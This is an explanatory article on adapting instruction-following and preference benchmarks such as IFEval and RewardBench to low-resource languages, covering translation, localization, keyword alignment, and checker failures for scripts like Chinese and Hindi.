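# Building instruction-following and preference benchmarks for low-resource languages

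## What the benchmarks measure and what makes a language low-resource

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare a model with rival models or with its own earlier versions. Two kinds of benchmark measure how well a chat model serves its users. Instruction-following benchmarks test whether a response meets the explicit requirements of a request, such as a word limit. Preference benchmarks test which of two responses people prefer, or how well an automatic evaluator predicts their choice.

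Most of the well-known benchmarks were written in English. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese and English, reports that instruction-following tests that a program can score are still mostly centred on English. Anyone who wants such tests for Yoruba or Finnish has to adapt the English ones or write new ones, and how hard that is depends on what the language lacks. Languages in this position are usually called "low-resource", a term that covers several different shortages.

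### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that tests only verifiable instructions. These are requirements that a short program, the checker, can assess without a human reader. This avoids subjective requests, such as one for a funny email, where two readers may disagree about whether the result is funny. IFEval has 541 English prompts and 25 types of verifiable instruction. Some types concern words and letters, such as including a keyword, avoiding one, or using the letter n at least three times. Others set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, or require a format such as JSON, a title in double angle brackets, or a response entirely in capitals.

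One prompt asks for a haiku about a lion that includes the words "forests" and "riddle" and contains no commas. The checker tests only for the two words and the absence of commas. None of the benchmark's 25 instruction types covers subject or metre, so a forty-syllable poem about a giraffe would pass if it met those conditions.

To build the set, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a simple request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and to reword the rest so that a model being tested could not succeed by knowing only one phrasing. Then they read and edited the reworded prompts one by one.

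IFEval has four scores because there are two ways to count and two ways to check. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the response meets every instruction. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions met. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring checks the original response and seven edited versions, which cover every combination of three edits: removing markdown symbols such as asterisks, dropping the first line, and dropping the last line. If any version passes, the instruction counts as met. This avoids failing a response only because it opens with "Sure, here it is:" or puts a required phrase in bold. It can also pass a response that should fail, such as one that meets a word limit only after losing its first line, so Zhou and colleagues offered the loose scores as a supplement to the strict ones.

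Take three prompts with two instructions each, and suppose a model answers as follows.

| Prompt | Instruction | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku about a lion | Include "forests" and "riddle" | met | met |
| | No commas | met | met |
| Email to a baker | End with "P.S. I do like the cake" | missed: the phrase is in bold | met |
| | At most 100 words | met | met |
| Story about a city | At least 300 words | met | met |
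| | No capital letters | missed: capitals throughout | missed |

Under strict scoring, only the haiku meets all its instructions, so prompt-level accuracy is 1/3 (33.3%) and instruction-level accuracy is 4/6 (66.7%). Under loose scoring, the email also passes, which raises prompt-level accuracy to 2/3 (66.7%) and instruction-level accuracy to 5/6 (83.3%).

The same three responses can therefore score anywhere from 33% to 83%, so an "IFEval score" means little unless its author names the variant. Some researchers average all four variants, which gives 62.5% here. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses that average to compare training data. The gap between scoring by instruction and scoring by prompt is also large in practice. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extended IFEval to 30 languages and found that, under strict scoring, GPT-4o followed 84.5% of individual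 instructions but followed every instruction in only 71.4% of prompts.

*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026; a different Zhou) reports that a fake model that prints "AAA" whatever the request scored 17.55 on IFEval, while GPT-2, a real language model from 2019, scores 19.72. The fake model earns points because "AAA" has no commas and stays under every word limit. A low IFEval score may therefore be almost no evidence of understanding, which matters for languages in which models score low. The paper also cites a finding by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues that rewording or reordering IFEval's prompts can cut scores by up to 61.8%, and translators reword every prompt. Some of the instruction types that translators inherit assume an alphabet with capital letters, and word limits assume spaces between words.

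### Preferences between responses

Judging whether an email is funny or advice is sound takes a reader. Preference evaluation starts from preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two responses, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The mark often records a human annotator's taste, but it doesn't have to. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as good if there is a demonstrable reason for the choice, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected response. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses checkers to make part of its data, in which one response obeys a verifiable instruction and three break it.

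People can also state preferences by voting between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which model wrote which. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Visitors ask their own questions, so the votes cover whatever they want from a chatbot, but a developer cannot recruit thousands of voters each time a model changes.

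One cheaper substitute is a model judge, a language model that reads the prompt and either chooses between two responses or grades a single one, with or without a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. That 2023 result is for questions written in English and may not hold in languages the judge handles less well.

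The other substitute is a reward model, which gives each response a number as an estimate of how much people would like it. A judge that compares two responses has both in front of it. A reward model, as *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. Developers usually train a reward model on preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, then

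P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Researchers then test the model by counting how often it scores the chosen response higher in pairs left out of training. Random guessing would be right half the time with two responses, and a quarter of the time on most RewardBench 2 prompts, which have four.

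Builders of benchmarks in other languages often work from four English ones. MT-Bench, also by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and mathematics, and human voters or a model judge assess the answers. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and reports its win rate, the average probability that a judge prefers its answer to a fixed baseline model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark and corrects its win rate for answer length. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard on the same principle. They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, discarded those not in English, and selected 500 difficult ones. RewardBench tests reward models instead of chat models, using 2,985 preference pairs about chat, safety and reasoning.

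IFEval scores the same response the same way every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't measure whether the content is any good. These four preference benchmarks can register that an answer is wrong, dull or rude, but they need a human or model judge, whose faults affect the score. On the original AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be detailed instead of concise. A checker like IFEval's needs no judge, so it is a sensible place to start when a builder has no trustworthy judge in the target language, as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of quality.

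### Who uses the scores

The most visible use of benchmarks is choosing a model. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, ran a public leaderboard that ranked open models partly by IFEval, and Zhou and Shbita took their GPT-2 figure from that leaderboard. Developers also use benchmarks to compare successive versions of a model during training. AlpacaEval was first used this way, to evaluate Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. Li and colleagues estimate that running Arena-Hard costs about $20 per model, which makes frequent testing affordable.

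These benchmarks can also help teams choose training data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* compared methods for picking a small, good subset of the training examples. The subsets raised scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the model trained on all the data still scored higher on IFEval, which tests instruction following. A team without such a test would have missed that difference.

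Developers also choose reward models by benchmark. They use reward models to train chat models by reinforcement learning, to filter training data, and to pick the best of several candidate responses. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicts well how a reward model will perform at picking the best response. It predicts reinforcement learning results less well, because those results can drop sharply when the reward model and the chat model come from different model families, regardless of the reward model's score.

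A team working on a language without such tests has to base all these choices on English scores or on the opinions of whichever speakers are available.

### Three kinds of scarcity

Researchers disagree on what "low-resource" means. Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, analysed 150 papers that apply the term to languages. Scarce data was the most common criterion, but authors also cited a shortage of speakers, linguists or researchers, missing software, and poverty. It helps benchmark builders to distinguish between these shortages, because money or effort that reduces one may not reduce the others.

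The first is a shortage of text, which leaves models with little to learn from and benchmark authors with little local material on which to base prompts. The web corpus in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) has 139 million documents in Dutch, 1.4 million in Burmese, and 272 in Nuer, a language of South Sudan and Ethiopia. The text that does exist may also come largely from one kind of source. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor corpus, reports that Bible pages fill a large part of the smaller collections, especially those in African languages.

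A language can have plenty of text but few qualified annotators, meaning people who read it well, can tell a natural sentence from a stiff translation, and have time to do the work. When Oepen and colleagues asked speakers to inspect samples of their corpus, the samples ranged from 50 to 1,000 documents, depending on who was available. Having more than one annotator matters because a single person's judgments can be very unrepresentative. Of two people who checked the Czech sample, one marked 34% of the texts as unnatural and the other marked 1%.

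Few evaluation sets is the shortage that a new benchmark directly repairs. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks covering 219 languages. To sort the languages they used the scheme of Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, probably the best-known published classification. It has six classes, based on how much labelled data (examples with human annotations) and how much plain text a language has:

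| Class | Name | Data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | practically none | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Greenlandic |
| 2 | Hopefuls | a small amount of labelled data | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Rising Stars | much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | Underdogs | very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Korean, Dutch |
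| 5 | Winners | plenty of both | English, Japanese |

Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those Joshi and colleagues counted, and class 5 holds seven. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that benchmarks covered a median of 14 kinds of task for class 5 languages, and one to three for most languages in classes 0 to 2. Instruction following made up about 1% of the testing in class 0.

The scheme is a rough guide. Joshi and colleagues counted labelled datasets in two catalogues and used Wikipedia to measure unlabelled text, so a language with a lot of web text but a small Wikipedia appears to have fewer resources than it does. The classes also don't reflect who is available to do the work. Nigatu and colleagues point out that Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, is in class 1 with Greenlandic, which has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland.

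Yoruba, Sanskrit, Finnish and Traditional Chinese show that a language can have some of the three shortages without the others. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, most of them in Nigeria, so a project with money can find annotators. Text is harder to find, and Zeng and colleagues count Yoruba among their low-resource languages, though their benchmark includes a Yoruba version of IFEval. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated the preference benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages for *M-RewardBench*, but Yoruba is not one of them.

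Sanskrit has a vast classical literature but very little everyday modern prose of the kind chatbot users want. It is also short of annotators, because few people grow up speaking it and the scholars who read it seldom write the kinds of text IFEval asks for, such as cover letters and travel blogs. Evaluation sets are scarce too, and neither Marco-Bench-MIF nor M-RewardBench includes Sanskrit.

Both benchmarks also leave out Finnish, even though it has plenty of text. Oepen and colleagues collected 49 million Finnish documents, or 73 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process). Their team included native speakers, and Finnish already had a general benchmark they could use. Finnish is low-resource, if at all, only in evaluation sets for particular kinds of test.

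Traditional Chinese is a written standard, not a separate language, and it has plenty of text. The HPLT corpus contains 157 million documents in Traditional Chinese, more than in Dutch, and millions of educated people read and write it daily. The shortage is in evaluation sets, and it is only partial. M-RewardBench has separate Simplified and Traditional Chinese versions, both translated from the English pairs with Google Translate. Marco-Bench-MIF has a single entry for "Chinese", with no separate one for the traditional script or for Taiwan's vocabulary and usage.

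## Translating and localizing an English instruction set

Translating IFEval is the quickest way to get an instruction-following test in a new language. The prompts already exist, many of the checkers work unchanged, and the result is a parallel set, with the same items in every language, so a builder can compare scores prompt by prompt. But each prompt is paired with a checker, and even a fluent translation can contain an instruction that the checker doesn't test or that makes no sense in the new language.

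Teams have put very different amounts of work into adapting English instruction sets. To test their Finnish chat model, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo translated IFEval's prompts with DeepL, a commercial translation service (*Got Compute, but No Data*, 2025). Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues translated IFEval into 14 Indic languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Sanskrit, and had one speaker of each language check the result (*IndicIFEval*, 2026). They call this part of their benchmark IndicIFEval-Trans. A second part, IndicIFEval-Ground, has new prompts based on local text. Marco-Bench-MIF, by Zeng and colleagues, covers 30 languages and changes the content of the prompts the most.

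### Sorting the prompts and dropping some

Before adapting a prompt, a translator has to know what it constrains. Zeng and colleagues sorted IFEval's prompts by the number of constraints (270 have one, 271 have more) and by whether a constraint concerns the form of the response or its content. They adapted prompts with a single formal constraint first and used them as reference points for the harder ones.

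This sorting doesn't show which prompts translation will damage. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *EuroAlpaca*, offer a scheme that does, though they made it for training data. They had a language model, backed by some fixed rules, decide how to treat 51,760 English training examples. It judged that 54.0% could go through machine translation whole and that 24.6% contained a part that had to stay as it was, such as computer code. The remaining 21.4% needed rewriting in the target language, mostly because the task depended on English grammar, spelling or letters. Their examples show how a fluent translation can ruin a task:

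| English task | After plain translation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Find a five-letter word that starts with "d" and ends with "s" (answer: "dress") | The Spanish answer is "vestido", which has seven letters | Answer with "dosis" |
| Correct "You was late to the party" | The French sentence comes out with no mistake in it | Write a French sentence with a similar mistake |
| Write a database query (answer begins with SELECT) | The Albanian answer begins with ZGJIDH, which no database accepts | Leave the query in its original form |
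| Translate an English sentence into French | Both sentences become Welsh | Translate only the instruction |

The percentages are one model's judgments about general training data, and IFEval has its own mix of instructions. A request for three bullet points is easy to translate. A request to use the letter "n" at least three times still works in Finnish but has no direct equivalent in Chinese.

IFEval also implicitly requires the response to be in English. A prompt that asks for capital letters depends on this. Hindi script has no capitals, so a model that answers the translated prompt in Hindi cannot comply. Jayakumar and colleagues put "Respond in English." in front of such prompts. The checker then works again, but the prompt now tests a different skill, reading Hindi and writing English. Zeng and colleagues instead change the capital-letter requirement for scripts to which it doesn't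 apply. They list Greek as one of these, although Greek has capital letters, so it helps to ask someone who reads the script before changing a constraint.

The same unwritten requirement distorts the Finnish scores in another way, because most of the translated prompts don't say that the response has to be in Finnish. Zosa and colleagues trained one version of their model on English examples only. It answered 47% of the Finnish prompts in Finnish but still met 31.4% of the instructions. Adding about 400 Finnish training examples raised the share of Finnish responses to 90%, an improvement any Finnish user would notice, but barely changed the IFEval score, which rose to 32.7%. The team caught this by running a language detector on the responses. Sant and colleagues address the problem in European-IFEval, a collection of IFEval versions for 50 languages, by recording for each prompt whether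 the response has to be in the target language.

Some prompts are better dropped than adapted. Zosa and colleagues removed the 31 prompts that ask for a response in a language other than English, leaving 510, because their model handled only English and Finnish. A team with a more multilingual model could have kept prompts that ask, in Finnish, for an answer in Hindi. Jayakumar and colleagues went from 541 prompts to 490 by removing those that made little sense outside English or that their translation model kept getting wrong. Marco-Bench-MIF has 541 prompts in every language.

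### Keeping the prompt and the checker on the same word

IFEval stores the prompt that the model reads separately from the values that the checker reads, such as a required word and the number of times it must appear. Translating only the prompts leaves English words in the checker's values, and translating the two separately may produce different words for the same thing.

Zeng and colleagues mention a prompt that requires the word "sneaker" at least ten times. Spanish has several words for a sneaker, including "zapatilla" and "tenis". Translation software might choose "zapatilla" in the sentence but "tenis" when it translates the keyword alone. A model that then writes "zapatilla" twelve times follows the prompt, but the checker counts "tenis", finds none and fails the response. Nearly every model would fail this prompt, even if its Spanish is good.

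If the prompt had forbidden the word, the mistake would raise the model's score instead. A response full of "zapatilla" would pass because the checker would look only for "tenis". IFEval has instructions that require keywords and instructions that forbid them, so these mismatches can partly cancel out in the total, and a plausible overall score doesn't show that the keywords are right.

Jayakumar and colleagues avoid the mismatch by changing the order of work. They extract the keywords from the English prompts and translate them first. Then they insert each translated keyword into the English prompt in place of the original, and only after that do they translate the whole prompt. Applied to the Spanish example, the procedure looks like this:

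| Step | Prompt | Checker's word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Use the word "sneaker" at least 10 times | sneaker |
| Translate the keyword | Use the word "sneaker" at least 10 times | tenis |
| Insert it into the English prompt | Use the word "tenis" at least 10 times | tenis |
| Translate the whole prompt | Usa la palabra "tenis" al menos 10 veces | tenis |

A program then searches each finished prompt for its keyword, and if the translation model has changed or dropped the word, a person restores it. The team considered identifying the keywords after translation instead, but nothing in the translated sentence marks them, and the team did not trust language models to identify them in low-resource languages.

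This method's weakness is that the software translates each keyword without context. In a prompt about cooking, "cook" became the Hindi word for a chef, so the team changed the English to "cooking" before translating. Two keywords can also get the same translation. A prompt for a haiku containing both "mom" and "mother" became a request for "माँ" and "माँ", which a model can satisfy with a single word. A script found such pairs by comparing the keywords before and after translation, and the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest alternatives.

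Keywords in other languages, by contrast, should stay untranslated. One prompt requires a German translation of a Chinese sentence without the German word "heute" (today). The translation model turned both the Chinese sentence and "heute" into Hindi. The new prompt therefore forbade a Hindi word in a German answer, a constraint any model would satisfy by default. To prevent this, Jayakumar and colleagues marked the keywords that had to stay in their original language and restored them after translation.

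Some of the failures occurred because the translation model followed a prompt instead of translating it. Given a prompt to summarize a passage, for example, it sometimes wrote a summary in Hindi. This happened more often when the prompt contained line breaks, so the team removed the line breaks or the word causing the problem before translation and restored them afterwards.

### Localizing the content

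A correctly translated prompt may still ask an Indian user to write as the president of the United States. Localization changes names, settings and constraints so that a prompt makes sense to speakers of the target language. In IndicIFEval-Trans, the president becomes the prime minister of India, and a question about what to do with a dime becomes one about a rupee.

Constraints often have to change along with the setting. One IFEval prompt asks for the best places to visit in Bohemia and forbids five words, including "Karlovy" and "Vary". Karlovy Vary is a famous spa town in Bohemia, so the model has to avoid an obvious answer. Jayakumar and colleagues moved the trip to Chennai and forbade words such as "Marina" and "Mylapore", which belong to well-known places in that city. If they had kept the Czech words, the constraint would have become trivial, since nobody writing about Chennai needs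 the word "Karlovy".

Zeng and colleagues divide localization into three operations:

- Lexical substitution replaces names, places and other culture-specific terms, and leaves the constraint where it was.
- Topical transposition moves the whole scenario to a familiar setting. Their example is a story about a child celebrating Thanksgiving, which becomes a story about Diwali.
- Pragmatic restructuring rewords the request in the way that speakers of the target language would normally make it.

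Language models did most of this rewriting, guided by themes such as food, crafts, landscape and social customs. Three models then voted on each result, and a person reviewed any prompt that a majority rejected. The vote saves human work when the models handle the language well, but it is less reliable in a language like Yoruba, where all three may accept the same unnatural sentence.

The amount of localization also varies more than the label "localized" suggests. Five languages (Arabic, Spanish, Malay, Yoruba and Chinese) have both a machine-translated version and a localized one. In the other 24 non-English languages, Zeng and colleagues fully localized only some of the 541 prompts: the 109 with a single formal constraint and a selection of the rest. They acknowledge that their changes mostly concern surface matters such as date formats and seldom address deeper conventions such as politeness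 in Japanese.

### Checking with programs and native speakers

Programs can find a missing keyword or bracket. Marco-Bench-MIF checked for six expected kinds of damage, including changed keywords, altered closing phrases and instructions about letter case that no longer applied. It also had one language model answer the prompts and another sort the failures into model weaknesses, defective prompts and errors in the checking code. Human reviewers started with the cases that the second model had flagged. This is a good way to find broken prompts, because when strong models keep failing a prompt, the prompt itself is often at fault. It misses prompts that a translation error has made too easy, because the second model examines only failures.

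People are needed to catch translation errors that leave every keyword in place. One IFEval prompt requires the response to end with "Is there anything else I can help with?" and forbids any further words after "with". The Hindi version has a natural closing phrase but forbids words after "साथ", a literal translation of "with" that does not occur in the phrase. Jayakumar and colleagues class this as translationese, wording that is grammatical but shows its foreign origin. The instruction also refers to a missing word, an error that a search for the required phrase would not reveal.

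One reviewer for each language read every prompt. Reviewers could accept a prompt, drop it, or correct its keywords, but they could not rewrite anything else. They overlooked minor grammatical mistakes if the meaning was clear. Of the 490 prompts, they accepted between 440 (Assamese) and 490 (Malayalam). They corrected keywords in every language, from 5 out of 200 in Malayalam and Urdu to 58 in Nepali and 61 in Sanskrit. The keywords they corrected were wrong or unsuitable words, although they already matched the checker because of the order in which the team had translated them.

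Each language lost only about 3% of its prompts on average at this stage, but the languages lost different ones. Only 321 prompts, or 59% of the original IFEval, survived in all 14. A strictly parallel set must drop every prompt that any language lost, so it shrinks as languages are added. Because only one person reviewed each language, we can't tell whether the Malayalam translations were flawless or the reviewer was lenient.

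Records of who checked each translation can also be wrong. Sant and colleagues assembled European-IFEval from existing sets and labelled each by origin. Ten sets came from native speakers or professional translators, ten from Marco-Bench-MIF, and thirty from a collection that a language model had translated and localized using Wikipedia text in the target language. They list the Finnish set among the first ten, but Zosa and colleagues describe only a DeepL translation. Unless someone corrected the set later, the label is wrong, and a user who relies on it would trust the Finnish scores too much.

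### Sets that rely mainly on translation

Several multilingual benchmarks do little or no localization. Multi-IF extends IFEval's single prompts into three-turn conversations and translates them into seven languages: Chinese, French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The extra turns test whether a model still follows an early instruction later in the conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn evaluation, reports that Multi-IF has 4,501 dialogues, while *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior et al., 2026) reports 3,192 prompts. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 4,501 three-turn dialogues should contain more than 3,192 prompts.

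CL-IFEval, by Victor Ojewale and colleagues, covers French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. Jayakumar and colleagues describe it as mainly translation, and they criticize MaXIFE, a benchmark for 23 languages, for translating without localizing.

Bonás and colleagues object that Multi-IF keeps English settings and can test only IFEval's 25 instruction types. A translated set will never include a request for three words with the Portuguese ending "-inho", which often marks a diminutive, because no English prompt contains one. They were introducing a rival benchmark written in Portuguese, but their objection is correct for any set that consists only of translations. A builder can avoid this limit by adding new instructions alongside the translated ones, as Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) did in *M-IFEval* for French, Japanese and Spanish.

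One advantage of plain translation over localization is that it keeps the topic the same, so a difference in a model's scores between languages has fewer possible causes. If the English prompt is about Bohemia and the Tamil prompt is about Chennai, the model may do better or worse in Tamil because of what it knows about Chennai. Translated prompts may therefore be better for measuring how much ability a model loses when the language changes, provided that the keywords are right and someone has read the translations.

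### Does machine translation understate a model's ability?

Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2024 on Marco-Bench-MIF. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 80.9% across all languages and IFEval's four scoring variants, GPT-4o 79.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, 75.1%. The weakest, Ministral 8B, averaged 35.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.3% in English and 62.3% in Yoruba, which was by far the hardest language for the models as a group. The paper's text puts even this model at only 50–60% in Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh, but the tables give it 80.2% in Nepali and 75.6% in Kazakh. Newer models do better still. Gemini 3 Pro met every instruction in 92.2% of the Nepali prompts in IndicIFEval-Trans, under loose scoring.

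The paper's abstract also states that machine-translated data understates accuracy by 7–22% compared with localized data. Jayakumar and colleagues repeat the figure in their review of earlier work. If it were right, it would be a strong argument for paying for localization, so it is worth checking against the tables.

Zeng and colleagues appear to report score drops in percentage points rather than as a percentage of the original score, since they describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop in Yoruba from 55.45% to 48.35% as 7.1%. The table below gives the gap in both units for the five languages that had two versions, averaged over 25 models. A positive gap means models scored higher on the localized prompts, and the percentage in brackets is the gap as a share of the localized score.

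| Language | Score | Localized | Machine-translated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Prompt-level | 51.29 | 48.77 | +2.52 (4.9%) |
| | Instruction-level | 72.82 | 70.97 | +1.85 (2.5%) |
| Chinese | Prompt-level | 55.24 | 53.60 | +1.64 (3.0%) |
| | Instruction-level | 76.34 | 74.86 | +1.48 (1.9%) |
| Malay | Prompt-level | 56.31 | 57.36 | −1.05 (−1.9%) |
| | Instruction-level | 67.10 | 68.09 | −0.99 (−1.5%) |
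| Spanish | Prompt-level | 63.27 | 64.58 | −1.31 (−2.1%) |
| | Instruction-level | 81.42 | 73.66 | +7.76 (9.5%) |
| Yoruba | Prompt-level | 22.13 | 19.77 | +2.36 (10.7%) |
| | Instruction-level | 36.27 | 34.19 | +2.08 (5.7%) |

Only one of the ten gaps exceeds seven points, and three favour the machine-translated version. The range doesn't fit individual models either, since the largest gap for any model is 17.05 points, for Ministral 8B on Spanish instructions. If the gaps are read as percentages of the score, some are well above 22%, such as 36% for Llama 3.1 70B on Yoruba prompts. One passage in the paper's appendix also contradicts the abstract by concluding that machine-translated benchmarks overestimate ability in complex cases.

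The one large average gap, in Spanish, is suspect. In the other four languages, the difference between instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy is almost the same in both versions. In Arabic, for example, it is 21.5 points for localized prompts and 22.2 for translated ones, but in Spanish it is 18.2 and 9.1. Bad translation probably doesn't explain this, because it would have to halve the difference while slightly raising the prompt-level score. The two Spanish versions more likely differ in their mix of instructions or in how the team scored them.

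The remaining gaps are one to three points, in both directions. With 541 prompts, a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about two points, so gaps of this size are weak evidence of a real difference. Yoruba is the most interesting case because machine translation is probably worst there. Of the 25 models, 18 scored higher on the localized Yoruba prompts, Qwen-Max by 10.4 points. But GPT-4o, one of the strongest models, scored 5.1 points lower.

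Even a reliable gap in scores would not show that translation errors caused it. Localized prompts differ from translated ones in content as well as correctness, and they may be easier. A model asked for a story about Diwali can naturally use the word "diyas" (the lamps lit for the festival), whereas the translated name of an American holiday dish fits awkwardly into a Malay story. The language models that rewrote the prompts may also have made the instructions clearer than they were in English. To separate these effects, a builder would need a third version that corrects the translation errors but keeps the American content. The score difference between the raw and corrected translations would measure the damage from errors, and the difference between the corrected and localized versions would measure the effect of the new content. A builder could also translate the localized prompts back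 into English, since better Yoruba could not explain a rise in English scores.

### How translation errors change scores

Research on other kinds of tests gives a better estimate of how much translation errors affect scores. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied DeepL translations of three English benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. They used language models to mark the translation errors, then compared eight models' results on items with and without marked errors, accounting for whether each model had solved the English original and whether the original was itself faulty.

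Models were 6–8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when a question contained a translation error. GPT-5.2, the error marker that agreed best with professional translators, found errors affecting 63% of the model answers studied, which implies an overall loss of about four points. In one Slovenian arithmetic problem, for example, feet had become metres, so the calculation no longer worked. The ranking of the models hardly changed in estimates of their scores without errors.

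The study is correlational, and sentences that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer. The marking was also rough. Even GPT-5.2 reached only 0.55 in agreement with the translators, where 1 means both marked the same passages. Still, four points is a more believable figure than 22 for an ordinary machine translation, at least for European languages that DeepL handles well.

Better translations tend to raise scores. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a method for retranslating benchmarks, and models such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones. The paper treats the higher scores as further evidence of quality, but a translation that made the questions easier would also raise scores. The paper has more direct evidence from Ukrainian, where a model judge preferred the new translation in 8,750 comparisons and the old one in 2,016.

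Errors and translationese can also raise scores. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues in which models trained on translated data adapted to its peculiarities and scored higher on tests that shared them. This is a particular risk for languages with little text, because developers often have nothing but translations to train on.

An experiment by Sant and colleagues shows how much translation can damage instructions in particular. They trained four small models on instruction data in 50 European languages. With plainly translated data, average accuracy on European-IFEval fell from 30.9% to 21.7%, even though the models' answers to open-ended questions became more similar to the reference answers. With data that kept codes, labels and constraints intact, accuracy rose to 34.9%. The models presumably learned from the plainly translated data that a response need not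 follow its instructions, because in so many of those examples the response no longer did.

In a test set, the same errors affect the models more evenly. If the prompt asks for "zapatilla" and the checker counts "tenis", good and bad models both fail, so the ranking may stay the same even though every score drops. A team can therefore tolerate some of these errors when choosing between two models, but not when reporting how well a model follows instructions in Yoruba. For that, at least one Yoruba speaker needs to read the prompts alongside the checker's settings.

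## Rewriting the automatic checks for other scripts and grammars

IFEval's checkers rely on assumptions about English. They treat a word as a run of letters, expect a sentence to end in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, and look for a keyword in only one form. When one of these assumptions fails, the checker still runs but gives a score that is too low or too high, even if the prompt is well translated and uses the same keyword as the checker.

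### Counting words and sentences

IFEval counts words with NLTK, a Python library for processing text, using a rule that takes any unbroken run of letters, digits or underscores as one word. Chinese characters count as letters, and Chinese has no spaces between words, so everything between two punctuation marks becomes a single word. Take this sentence:

今天天氣很好，我們去公園散步。("The weather is nice today, so we're going for a walk in the park.")

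The example sentence has 13 characters, which most readers would divide into eight words. IFEval counts two, one on each side of the comma. If a prompt requires at least 300 words, a response with 38 such sentences has 304 words and should pass, but IFEval counts 76 and fails it. The response would need 150 such sentences, or 1,200 words, to pass. If a prompt requires fewer than 300 words, a response of nearly 1,200 words would pass.

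The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, reproduces an IFEval prompt that asks for a summary of more than 300 words without any commas. In Chinese, the checks for these two instructions interfere with each other. The comma checker looks only for the English comma, so a response that uses the Chinese comma (，) still passes. The word counter treats each unbroken stretch of Chinese text as one word, so leaving out the commas lowers the count. For a 38-sentence text, it falls from 76 to 38. A model that ignores the comma ban therefore gets credit for twice as many words as one that obeys it.

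In Hindi, the word count is too high instead. Python's standard pattern matching doesn't treat Hindi vowel signs as letters, so it splits words at them and counts हिन्दी ("Hindi") as three words. This makes a minimum length too easy to reach and a maximum too easy to exceed. Thai has both problems, because it has no spaces between words and some of its vowels and tone marks split them.

Sentence counts fail because NLTK's English sentence splitter doesn't recognize the Chinese full stop (。) or the danda (।), the vertical stroke that ends a sentence in Hindi and several other Indic languages, so it counts ten Hindi sentences in a row as one. To fix both kinds of count, Jayakumar and colleagues added the Indic NLP Library, which has rules for splitting words and sentences in Indic scripts. Thai sentences are harder to count because they usually have no end mark, and readers may disagree about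 where one ends.

### Capital letters, punctuation and single letters

Text in a script without capital letters fails both IFEval's all-capitals check and its all-lowercase check, because Python counts a text as lowercase only if it contains at least one lowercase letter. Greek and Finnish have capitals, but text in these languages also fails because both checks run a language detector and accept only English. A builder who keeps these instructions therefore has to change the expected language.

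Quotation marks cause the same trouble as commas. One instruction requires double quotation marks around the whole response, and the checker accepts only the straight English kind ("). A response in Taiwan's 「」 or the French « » fails, although a local reader would say it follows the instruction.

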